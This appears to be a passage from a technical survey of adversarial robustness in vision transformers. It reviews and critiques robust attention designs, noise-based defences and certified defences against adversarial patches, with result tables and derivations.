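*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (CVPR 2026) argues that convolutions may conflict with what adversarial training does to a ViT. It found that the early layers of adversarially trained ViTs rely more on global than on local relations between patches, so a hybrid that adds local convolutions could work against this. The first attention layer in TeCoA and FARE has a nearly constant output, which also suggests that early attention in a robust model does something other than detect local detail.

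The paper also introduces gradient path masking, a way of examining how information flows through a ViT, and identifies the residual path as a major source of useful information for the attacker. The reason is easiest to see in a layer that computes $z + g(z)$. If $J$ is the Jacobian of $g$, the gradient with respect to the layer's input is

$$\nabla_z L = \left(I + J^{\top}\right)\nabla_{\text{out}} L$$

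The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual path, which passes the gradient back unchanged. The other term comes from the path through attention or the feed-forward layer. Blocking the gradient through either path shows how much an attack depends on that path.

If an attack fails once the residual terms are removed from its gradient, this shows that the residual path helps the attacker search, but not that the network would be safer with a weaker residual path. ViT-B/16 has 24 layers with a residual connection, so the full gradient is a sum over $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, paths. Removing the residual term in every layer leaves only the path through all 24 layers. An attack that then fails has lost nearly all of its gradient, as it would with gradient masking. The residual path also can't fool a ViT on its own, because a perturbation reaches the CLS token only through attention.

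To ease the suspected conflict, *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* proposes adversarial training in two stages, which are unrelated to AdvXL's two resolutions. It reports that this improves both robustness and generalisation in several ViT variants and works with different training methods. The conflict itself is less certain, because a convolutional stem improved robust accuracy at 4/255 in every ViT that Singh and colleagues tested, and XCiT, which has convolutions in every block, beat the plain ViT-S under the same recipe. If convolutions do interfere with learning global relations, their benefits outweighed the harm in those models. A direct test would be to train three ViTs with the same recipe, one with convolutions only in the stem, one with them only in early blocks and one with them only in late blocks.

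### What the benign-overfitting theorem proves

Adversarial training tends to overfit, which is why Gopal and colleagues designed SAFER. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove that overfitting can be benign in a simplified ViT, meaning that the model can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data.

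Each of their artificial images has $M$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $d$ numbers. One token is a signal, $\mu_+$ for one class and $\mu_-$ for the other. The two signals are perpendicular and have the same length $\|\mu\|$. All other tokens are random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, perpendicular to both signals. The attacker may move each token by a Euclidean distance of up to $\tau$. The model has one softmax attention layer, averages that layer's outputs over the tokens and applies a fixed linear layer. Training changes only the query, key and value matrices.

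The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, $\text{SNR} = \|\mu\|/(\sigma_p\sqrt{d})$, and on the attacker's budget. If $N$ training images and the SNR satisfy certain conditions, the loss on attacked training images falls below any chosen $\epsilon$, and with high probability the errors on new images are at most

$$\text{clean: } \exp\!\left(-C\,d\,\text{SNR}^2\right), \qquad \text{attacked: } \exp\!\left(-C\,d\,\text{SNR}^2\left(1-\tfrac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right)$$

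for some constant $C$. Since $d\,\text{SNR}^2 = \|\mu\|^2/\sigma_p^2$, only the strength of the signal relative to the noise matters here. If $C = 1$ and the signal is four times as long as $\sigma_p$, the bound on clean error is about one in nine million. An attacker who can move each token by half the signal's length raises the bound to $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%.

The theorem distinguishes two cases by the size of $\tau$, with $d_h$ as the length of the queries and keys:

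- If $\tau$ is at most on the order of $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, attention learns to pick out the signal, much as in ordinary training.
- If $\tau$ is larger but still at most on the order of $\|\mu\|$, the perturbations cancel the updates to the query and key matrices. Attention stays nearly uniform, and the ViT behaves like a linear model. It can still succeed, but needs more images or a stronger signal.

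In the second case, "on the order of" leaves out a limit on the attacker's budget $\tau$. The signals are $\sqrt{2}\,\|\mu\|$ apart, so an attacker with $\tau = 0.71\,\|\mu\|$ can move both to their midpoint. The two classes then look the same, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The bound on attacked error can therefore hold only for smaller budgets, although the formula gives a value below 1 for $\tau$ up to $\|\mu\|$.

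The model leaves out residual connections, layer normalisation, the CLS token and a separate feed-forward layer. It also assumes that training finds the worst perturbation exactly, while PGD only approximates it. The budget applies to tokens, so the theorem doesn't describe how far a pixel change of 4/255 would move the tokens.

The width condition is the least realistic. It requires $d$ to be at least on the order of $N^2 d_h/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. For ImageNet, $N^2$ alone is about 1.6 trillion, while a token in ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers. Zhang and colleagues report experiments on small image datasets that agree with their predictions, but their proof does not cover a ViT of normal width.

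## Replacing the attention layer

An attention layer scores each pair of tokens, converts the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the value vectors. Designers have tried to make it more robust by changing the scores or the averaging, by adding randomness, and by leaving some tokens out. Many papers test only models trained on clean images, so they don't show whether the change adds anything to adversarial training. All the results below come from standard attacks, none of them designed for the new layer.

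### Limiting the scores

Ordinary attention gives token $j$ the score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}$, so an attacker can raise the score by making the key longer. When Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved that this kind of attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, they also proposed a replacement based on distance:

$$s_{ij} = -\frac{\|q_i-k_j\|^2}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{2\,q_i\cdot k_j - \|q_i\|^2 - \|k_j\|^2}{\sqrt{64}}$$

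The term $\|q_i\|^2$ is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. That leaves a dot product with a penalty on long keys. If a query has length 10 and the attacker lengthens a key that points in the same direction, the score rises until the key also has length 10, then falls.

The Lipschitz constant is finite only if queries and keys share one weight matrix. Each token's distance to itself is then zero, so no other token can score higher, and distant tokens get almost no weight. With the score $-(x_i-x_j)^2$ and the same tokens 0, 10 and −10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output by about 0.1, compared with 5.8 for the dot product. The disadvantage is that a head must now give a pair of tokens the same score in both directions.

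Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, keep the dot product and add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{layers, heads}} \left[\sigma_{\max}^2(W_Q) + \sigma_{\max}^2(W_K) + \sigma_{\max}^2(W_V)\right]$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of a head's query, key or value matrix. One step of the power method per training step estimates it well enough. Hu and colleagues motivate the penalty with a bound on the layer's local Lipschitz constant that shrinks as these values shrink. For the 197 normalised tokens of ViT-B/16 and matrices of norm 1, the bound is about 12 billion, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The penalty also ignores the learned scale $\gamma$ in layer normalisation, which could grow and offset the reduction in the matrices' norms.

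They compared the designs on a ViT-B fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The budget was 2/255 after ordinary training and 8/255 after adversarial training (AT in the table):

| Attention | Clean | PGD, 2 steps | AutoAttack | Clean, AT | PGD, 20 steps, AT | AutoAttack, AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% | 82.7% | 52.7% | 48.3% |
| Distance-based | 90.7% | 18.8% | 8.3% | 68.9% | 43.9% | 39.8% |
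| With singular-value penalty | 96.5% | 52.9% | 10.4% | 87.2% | 52.6% | 48.8% |

After ordinary training, the penalty raised accuracy by 21 points under two steps of PGD but by only 1.3 points under AutoAttack. After adversarial training, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by half a point on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it lowered robust accuracy from 26.1% to 22.8% and clean accuracy from 61.2% to 54.9%. For an adversarially trained ViT-B on ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and accuracy under 100 steps of PGD by 0.2 points.

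Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 0.5 points under AutoAttack across all models after adversarial training, but some of the results for smaller models can't be right. Their adversarially trained ViT-S with the penalty kept 31.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD but 47.1% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack. The two figures must come from different models or settings, or one of the attacks failed.

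Distance-based attention made the ViT-B both less accurate and less robust. The comparison may be unfair to distance-based attention, because the models started from pre-trained weights. If those weights came from ordinary attention, they would not suit a different attention score. Some runs also failed completely. For example, ConViT, a ViT variant, reached only 10% accuracy with distance-based attention on a ten-class dataset, which is no better than guessing.

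Adversarial training took 2.5 times as long with the penalty and 4.3 times as long with distance-based attention. Training for more epochs is probably a better use of the extra time. When Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-S for six times as many epochs, its robust accuracy rose by almost five points.

A newer design limits the scores at almost no cost. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, scale every key to length 1 and leave the queries alone:

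$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(q_i \cdot \frac{k_j}{\|k_j\|}\right)$$

In ordinary attention, a key vector with a large norm can receive high attention from many queries. Govindarajan and colleagues argue that this makes a model rely on a few parts of the image. In one of their examples, an ordinary ViT recognised a flock of macaws from the birds near the top, and gave the wrong label once noise covered that area. A ViT with scaled keys used all the birds and still labelled the image correctly.

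Even when every key is scaled to length 1, an attacker can make one token take nearly all the attention by changing the direction of its key. The token's score can't exceed the length of the query, but training doesn't limit that length. If a query has length 10, a key that points the same way scores 10. If the other 196 keys are at right angles to the query, they score 0, and the token with the matching key gets 99% of the weight.

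### Making the average resistant to outliers

The distance formula also shows that attention is a kind of local average. When all keys have the same length, the softmax weights depend only on the distance between query and key, and they fall along a bell curve as that distance grows. Statisticians call this kernel regression, and some researchers have borrowed methods from statistics to make the average less sensitive to noise.

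Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2024), in *Elliptical Attention*, replace the score with

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} M k_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad M = \text{diag}(m_1,\dots,m_{64}), \quad 0 \le m_c \le 1$$

The weight $m_c$ estimates how strongly the output depends on coordinate $c$. The model calculates it from the value vectors of neighbouring layers, so it adds no learned parameters. If $m_c$ is 0.1, a change in that coordinate of the query changes the scores by only a tenth as much as it would without the weight.

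Nielsen and colleagues prove a smaller bound on the change in the output than the one for ordinary attention, where every $m_c$ is 1. But they perturb only the query in their proof, while an attacker who changes the image also changes the keys and values. Training can also undo the effect by making the query matrix ten times as large in the coordinate whose weight is 0.1.

Govindarajan and colleagues tested elliptical attention, their own design and a combination of the two in a ViT-Tiny trained on clean ImageNet images:

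| Attention | Clean | One gradient step | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.5% | 54.2% | 43.7% | 47.2% | 26.6% |
| Keys of length 1 | 73.3% | 56.9% | 45.3% | 50.7% | 27.3% |
| Elliptical | 71.5% | 56.0% | 46.3% | 58.0% | 27.4% |
| Both | 72.5% | 56.4% | 47.3% | 59.2% | 28.5% |

Elliptical attention was 10.8 points more accurate than ordinary attention under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from random changes to the image, but only 0.8 points more accurate under AutoAttack. Scaling the keys added 0.7 points under AutoAttack, and a little under half of that gain came from better accuracy on clean images. Of the clean images it classified correctly, the ordinary model still classified 36.6% correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 37.2% for the model with scaled keys and 39.4% for the model with both changes.

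An undefended ViT-Tiny that keeps 26.6% accuracy was almost certainly attacked with a very small perturbation budget, closer to 0.001 than to 4/255. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, AutoAttack reduced DeiT-S to 22.1% at 0.001 and to zero at 4/255. None of these four models had adversarial training, so the results don't show whether the small gains would add to the robustness it provides. Scaled keys are still worth trying because they improved clean accuracy, including in larger ViTs.

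Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, give unusual tokens less influence on the average:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{joint}}\,K(q_i-k_j)\,v_j}{\sum_j \omega_j^{\text{marginal}}\,K(q_i-k_j)}$$

Here $K$ is the bell curve. The weights $\omega$ are small for tokens far from the rest, based on keys and values together in the numerator and on keys alone in the denominator. One of the rules tested, the Huber loss, gives full weight to tokens within a certain distance and a quarter of that weight to a token four times as far away. Computing the weights requires an iterative procedure in every layer, which adds to the running time. A faster variant draws several random groups of tokens, finds the group whose average closeness to the query is the median, and averages only the values in that group.

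Han and colleagues report about the same accuracy as ordinary transformers on clean data and better accuracy under attack. But robust statistics assumes that most of the data is sound, which is reasonable when a sticker covers only a few tokens. PGD changes every patch, so there may be no outliers to find. Testing the median variant also requires a carefully designed attack, because its groups are random and it chooses between them with a hard switch that gives no useful gradient. CrossMax, part of the defence that Zhang and colleagues broke, caused a similar problem for attackers.

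*Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) observes that attention often concentrates on a few unstable tokens. It adds a pooling step, over a learned area, that lets each token's neighbours take part in attention, and a loss that makes different tokens attend to different places. Averaging a 3 × 3 neighbourhood with equal weights would reduce a change in one token to a ninth of its size but spread it to nine positions. Like attention spread over many tokens, the pooling should help more against isolated damage than against a coordinated change to the whole image.

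### Noise and secret tokens

Random noise inside a network can blur the effect of a perturbation, and it matters which directions the noise takes. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, run a trained network on clean and modified images, record how the activations $x$ of one layer change, and add noise with the same pattern:

$$\tilde{x} = x + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; a\,C), \qquad C = \text{Cov}(x^{\text{modified}} - x^{\text{clean}})$$

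The constant $a$ sets the strength. They then freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the later ones on clean images, so that those layers learn to ignore the directions in which attacks usually push.

Most of the experiments used a small convolutional network and greyscale pictures of clothing. Under AutoAttack's version of PGD at a budget of 0.16, accuracy was 33% with this structured noise, 4% with equally strong noise in all directions and zero without noise. Stronger noise lowered clean accuracy. Adversarial training worked better than the structured noise, with 74% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, compared with 57%.

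Preble and colleagues also added noise after the first block of a ViT-Tiny fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They found that structured noise may help there too, but did not compare it with adversarial training. They also do not mention averaging over the noise when they describe their attacks. In the study by Popovic and colleagues, averaging over only five draws turned a small apparent gain into a loss. Random entangled tokens, a 2024 ViT defence by Gong and colleagues that Islam and colleagues cite, should first be tested against attacks that average over random draws.

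*Robustness Tokens* (2025) relies on secrecy instead. It adds a few learned tokens $r$ to the input of a finished model $f$, whose weights stay the same. Training chooses $r$ so that clean images keep their old representation, which means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos\big(f([x, r]),\, f(x)\big)\right]$$

and so that attacked images get a representation close to that of their clean versions. This is cheap, because a ViT-B needs only 768 new numbers per token. But the tokens are the same for every image, so anyone who obtains the complete model has them too and can run PGD with them in place. A test against an attacker who lacks them measures only how well attacks on the original model transfer.

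### Processing only some of the tokens

The human eye sees sharply only where it is looking. Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, imitate this in a transformer that processes only part of the image in each block. Small convolutions first mix each token with its neighbours, so that its query, key and value contain information at three scales. A linear layer then computes two numbers from each query, and the token takes part in the block only if the first is larger:

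$$g_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell_{i,0} > \ell_{i,1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\bar{g}_b - \beta\right)^2$$

Tokens with $g_i = 0$ skip the attention and feed-forward layers and stay in the residual stream unchanged. The second term of the loss pushes $\bar{g}_b$, the share of tokens selected in block $b$, towards a target $\beta$ for each of the $B$ blocks.

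Akkaya and colleagues trained the model on clean images from 100 ImageNet classes and compared it with DeiT-S. With a target of 50%, it needed 35% fewer arithmetic operations and was slightly more accurate on clean images. They warn that it may not run any faster, because rearranging the tokens also takes time. The table gives its accuracy under some of their attacks, all at 8/255:

| Attack | DeiT-S | Target 50% | Target 20% |
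|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 81.9% | 75.4% |
| One step from a random start | 21.9% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps, no random start | 6.5% | 17.9% | 41.5% |
| APGD-CE, 10 steps | 8.9% | 15.2% | 46.7% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR, 10 steps | 10.3% | 22.0% | 54.6% |
| Gradient steps with momentum, 10 steps | 0.9% | 3.1% | 16.6% |

Average accuracy under attack reportedly rose from 26.3% to 33.3%, a relative increase of 27%. This average includes a test with random noise, which is not an attack. Under the momentum attack, the model with a target of 50% kept 3.1% accuracy, so its gain over DeiT-S at this budget is at most a few percentage points.

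The large gain in robustness measured for the model with a target of 20% may not be real, because one gradient step fooled the model more often than ten steps of APGD, which usually means the stronger attack failed. It probably failed because the token selection uses a hard comparison, which has no useful gradient. The attacks therefore had gradients for altering the selected tokens, but not for changing which tokens were selected. Akkaya and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the comparison during training but left it out of the attacks. An adaptive attack would use that approximation on the backward pass, or try directly to make the model skip the patches that show the object. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, would be another simple check.

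With all tokens selected, only the convolutions distinguish the model from DeiT-S. In this setting, clean accuracy was highest, at 84.5%, but accuracy under APGD-CE was 7.1%, lower than for DeiT-S. The convolutions therefore seem to improve clean accuracy, while token selection seems to produce the apparent robustness. That robustness conflicts with the argument of Nafez and colleagues that attention over fewer tokens is easier to attack. Until someone runs an adaptive attack, masked gradients are a better explanation for the conflict than a real benefit of dropping tokens.

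### Differential attention

The developers of differential attention, which subtracts one attention map from another, wanted to make transformers less distractible and did not design it as a defence. The two maps have separate queries and keys but share the values:

$$o = (A_1 - \lambda A_2)\,V$$

If both attention maps put some weight on an irrelevant patch, the subtraction removes most of that weight. However, Takahashi and colleagues showed that the subtraction can also amplify an attacker's perturbation.

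Take a single attention weight, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be its gradients with respect to the image in the two maps. With $\theta$ as the angle between them and $\rho = \|g_2\|/\|g_1\|$, the gradient of the difference satisfies

$$\|g_1-\lambda g_2\|^2 = \|g_1\|^2\left(1 + \lambda^2\rho^2 - 2\lambda\rho\cos\theta\right)$$

The subtraction increases sensitivity whenever the bracket is larger than 1, which happens when $\cos\theta < \lambda\rho/2$. With the usual starting value $\lambda = 0.8$ and gradients of equal length, the condition holds at any angle above 66 degrees. At right angles, the gradient is 1.28 times as long as that of the first map alone. Two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles, so subtraction makes the layer more sensitive unless training aligns the two gradients.

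Takahashi and colleagues argue that training tends to make the gradients of the two attention maps oppose each other. To focus on an informative patch, the model needs a high weight in the first map and a low one in the second. A pixel change that makes a patch look more informative raises the first weight and lowers the second, which increases the difference between them. Noise that moves both maps in the same direction still cancels, but an attacker can choose changes that don't cancel. In ViTs with one attention layer, trained on small images, the two gradients opposed each other more than half the time.

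They then attacked one-layer models on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 1/255. Attack success is the share of images whose predicted label changed:

| Starting value of λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 40.7% | 67.7% | 85.0% | 75.3% | 49.6% | 41.6% |

The results fit the formula for starting values of $\lambda$ up to 0.8. Above 0.8, attack success should keep rising if the gradients oppose each other and have fixed length, but it did not. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that too much cancellation makes the model less vulnerable again. Training also changes $\lambda$, the gradients and the angle between them, so the starting value alone doesn't determine the sensitivity. The default value was the least robust of the six, while clean accuracy was only 1 to 2 points lower at 0.5 and 0.9.

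Depth affects how well differential attention resists small perturbations. Takahashi and colleagues trained models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers. At 1/255, PGD and AutoAttack succeeded most often on the one-layer model with differential attention. They succeeded less often as depth increased, until the model was more robust than an ordinary ViT. At 4/255, attacks on both designs nearly always succeeded. The benefit may also depend on the data. With four layers on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, PGD at 1/255 changed 28.2% of labels with differential attention and 23.1% with ordinary attention. At 4/255, it changed slightly fewer labels with differential attention (63.2%) than with ordinary attention (64.9%).

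Their explanation is that every layer cancels part of the perturbation, so that a change of length $\|\Delta\|$ leaves the layer with a length of at most

$$\alpha\,L\,\|\Delta\|, \qquad \alpha < 1$$

where $L$ is the layer's local Lipschitz constant and $\alpha$ stands for the cancellation. But $L$ already describes the layer after the subtraction, so $\alpha$ counts the cancellation twice. They didn't measure $\alpha$ separately either, and the layers' average sensitivity rose with depth. The greater robustness of deep models at 1/255 is a real measurement, but its cause is still unknown.

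On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 1/255 cut the success rate of 1/255 attacks on a model with differential attention from 85.0% to 43.0%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 73.8%. Training at 0.25/255 raised clean accuracy to 95.2%, an implausibly large gain from such small perturbations, so the runs may have differed in other ways. Attacks at 1/255 succeeded slightly more often against this model than against the one without adversarial training. Takahashi and colleagues did not train an ordinary ViT on the same attacks, so it is unclear whether the subtraction in differential attention still does harm after adversarial training.

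## Keeping adversarial patches from deciding the label

A sticker leaves most of the image unaltered. If a model labels many partial views of the image separately and takes a vote, the sticker can affect only the views that contain some of it, however strongly it draws attention there. If there are too few of those views to change the winning label, the label is guaranteed to withstand every sticker up to a given size. This guarantee covers adaptive attacks too, so verifying it doesn't require finding the strongest attack.

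### Labelling an image from a strip

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) show the model one vertical strip of the image at a time, usually 19 of the 224 pixel columns, and combine its predictions by voting. The voting scheme comes from an earlier defence for convolutional networks. Those networks need a complete grid of pixels, so the earlier defence fills the hidden area with zeros, and the network processes it along with the rest.

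A ViT accepts any number of tokens, and each token already carries its position vector, so the model can drop the tokens of fully hidden patches and run on the rest. A strip of 19 pixels overlaps two or three columns of the patch grid, which leaves 28 or 42 tokens instead of 196. Patches on the edge of the strip keep their token, with zeros for the hidden pixels. Dropping the other tokens barely changed the accuracy on strips. Because they are dropped before the first block, a sticker outside the strip cannot affect the computation.

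An ordinary ViT isn't trained on such narrow views, so Salman and colleagues fine-tuned theirs for 30 epochs on ImageNet photographs, each reduced to one random strip.

### How large the lead must be

A strip can start at any of 224 positions, and one that runs past the right edge continues from the left. The model labels each strip, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for class $c$.

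A sticker $m$ pixels wide that begins at pixel column $q$ touches a strip of width $b$ if the strip starts anywhere from $q-b+1$ to $q+m-1$. The number of these positions is

$$\Delta = m + b - 1$$

For a sticker of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, and strips of 19 pixels, $\Delta$ is 50. The other 174 votes can't change. In the worst case, all 50 touched strips had voted for the winner $c$ and now vote for the same rival. The winner loses 50 votes and the rival gains 50, so the lead shrinks by 100. The label is certain to survive if

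$$n_c > \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta$$

The lead must therefore exceed 100. If only two classes receive votes, 163 to 61 is enough and 162 to 62 is not.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images that meet this condition and get the correct label, is a lower bound on accuracy under any sticker of that size. The condition is also cautious, because if only 30 of the 50 touched strips had voted for the winner, the lead could shrink by at most 80. The sticker's height doesn't enter the formula, so the same guarantee covers a band 32 pixels wide that runs from top to bottom and takes up 14% of the image.

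### What the vote costs

Salman and colleagues measured these results on ImageNet, with certified accuracy for a 2% sticker and running time on an A100 graphics card:

| Model | Strip width | Clean | Certified | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, no defence | – | 81.8% | – | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
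| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

ViT-S is about the same size as ResNet-50 but has 13 points more certified accuracy and runs ten times as fast. The speed clearly comes from dropping tokens, but the accuracy gap is less clearly due to the architecture. When Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on strips of 37 pixels, it reached 27%, which narrowed the gap to about six points. The two networks also started from differently trained checkpoints, and training made a large difference in the sticker tests by Bai and colleagues.

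With strips of 37 pixels, the lead has to exceed 136 instead of 100. Certified accuracy stayed almost the same anyway, because a wider strip is easier to label.

Using only every $s$-th strip saves the most time. A sticker then touches $\lceil (m+b-1)/s \rceil$ strips, which is five out of 23 for $s = 10$, so the lead must exceed 10 votes. A stride that divides 224, such as 8, is better because it keeps the strips evenly spaced. With $s = 10$, the strips start at 0, 10, ..., 220. If they wrap around the image, the last gap is only 4 pixels, and a sticker at the left edge touches six strips.

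### Hiding the sticker instead

A strip shows the model less than a tenth of the image. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, turn this around and hide only enough to cover the sticker. Their method works with any classifier:

1. Choose a set of masks such that every possible sticker lies completely under at least one of them. For stickers of 32 × 32 pixels, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough.
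2. Label the image under each mask. If all labels agree, return that label.
3. If they disagree, take each view with a minority label and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the label stays the same throughout, return it.
4. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

The guarantee holds for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a sticker, at least one mask hides it completely, and under that mask the attacked and clean images are identical. The classifier therefore labels this view correctly, whichever second mask is added. A wrong label can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the sticker and restores the correct label.

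Two masks hide at most 16% of the image, so the classifier sees far more of it than it would in a single strip. But certification takes a lot of computation, because 36 masks give 666 combinations to check. Labelling a clean image usually takes only the 36 views of step 2.

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) saves time by moving the masks inside the network. It restricts attention in the early blocks to small groups of tokens, for example one column of the patch grid. A sticker 32 pixels wide then affects at most three of the 14 columns, and the model masks columns of tokens instead of pixels. Only the layers after the masks need to run repeatedly, and in the fastest versions these are an average and a linear layer.

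They compared the defences on one A4000 graphics card, again with a 2% sticker on ImageNet:

| Defence (ViT-B) | Clean | Certified | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Vote over strips, most robust | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| Vote over strips, fastest | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |
| PatchCURE, 12 restricted blocks | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, 9 restricted blocks, wider groups | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
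| PatchCleanser, fastest | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by about one point and makes the model roughly ninety times slower. PatchCURE can run at nearly full speed, but restricting attention to single columns in all twelve blocks lowers clean accuracy by six points even before any masks are applied. With more pre-training data, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy.

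Masking works only if the classifier can still recognize masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two convolutional networks for traffic signs. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% and 4.8% of test images on the two networks. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) also improves PatchCleanser by changing how the classifier is trained.

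### A higher figure that is not a guarantee

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy for a ViT-B/16 and a sticker covering 2% of the image, which would be far better than any result above. CertMask needs only one round of masks, placed so that every possible sticker lies under six of them. If the masked images get different labels and some class has exactly six votes, CertMask picks that class. Otherwise it picks the majority class.

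An attacker can defeat this rule with a sticker that fools the model in all but one of the views where it is visible. The correct class then has seven votes, so the special case no longer applies and the wrong majority wins. The paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for this sticker size, so the sticker is visible in about 1,170 views. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover a sticker, and none proves that the vote returns the correct label. PatchCleanser includes a second round because one round can't reliably distinguish the clean view from the manipulated ones.

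The 75.5% should therefore not count as certified. The next-highest figure for this sticker size is 64.9% certified accuracy (82.4% clean), which Lyu and colleagues quote for an earlier ViT-based defence, MSGreedyCutout.

### Images that may already carry a sticker

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels. A deployed model may receive an image that has already been attacked, and its operator wants to know whether the predicted label for that image can be trusted.

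The vote over strips can show that a sticker hasn't changed an image's label. If the label leads by more than 100 votes, every image that differs from this one by a single sticker gets the same label, including the clean original. PatchCleanser's check can't confirm this for a successfully attacked image, because the mask over the sticker brings back the original label, which differs from the model's label for the unmasked image.

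In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) solve this by checking combinations of up to four masks. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with 16 × 16-pixel stickers. Among the images whose label had changed, MRCert recovered and certified the correct label for 35.1%, while PatchCURE did so for none. The extra masks make clean images harder to certify. For 32 × 32-pixel stickers, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean images and PatchCURE 53.4%, with about 81% clean accuracy for both. A vote over strips certified 41.2%, but its clean accuracy was ten points lower. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

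### Larger stickers, more stickers and changes everywhere

All these guarantees assume a maximum sticker size. The vote over strips uses this size only when the lead is checked, so one model can have certificates for several sizes. The ViT-B with 19-pixel strips certified 43.8% of images for stickers covering 1% of the image, 38.3% for 2% and 34.3% for 3%. PatchCleanser needs the size in advance because its masks depend on it. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, notes that larger stickers need larger masks. A sticker slightly wider than expected may not fit under any mask, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

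If a patch is at least 94 pixels wide, even a unanimous vote of 224 strips can't guarantee that the patch won't change the label. The clothing stickers of Cools and colleagues started at 128 × 128 pixels.

Two 32-pixel stickers placed side by side with a gap between them can touch 100 strips, so the winning label's lead would have to exceed 200 votes. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the vote over strips could certify any image against two stickers of 48 × 48 pixels or larger.

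The guarantee does not cover small changes spread over the whole image. A perturbation of 4/255 per pixel value affects every strip and the unmasked part of every masked image. The ViT that labels these views has had no adversarial training, so there is no reason to expect it to resist PGD.

### A median filter before the vote

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, aim at the case of several stickers. They filter the image, then pass it to the voting scheme of Salman and colleagues. For each pixel $i$, the filter looks for the colour $z$ closest overall to the colours $x_j$ in a small window $W_s(i)$:

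$$\hat{x}_i^{(s)} = \arg\min_z \sum_{j \in W_s(i)} w_{ij}\,\|z - x_j\|_2$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are larger for pixels that are nearby, similar in colour and, optionally, marked as important by an attention map. The filter applies these weights in windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and blends the results, giving more weight to the window whose pixels are most alike.

Khanal and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with stickers in the corners of the image:

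| Stickers | Filtered-ViT, clean | Filtered-ViT, robust | Vote without filter, clean | Vote without filter, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 85.1% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 43.8% |
| Four of 1% | 79.8% | 46.3% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| One of 4% | 67.5% | 36.7% | 64.7% | 35.3% |

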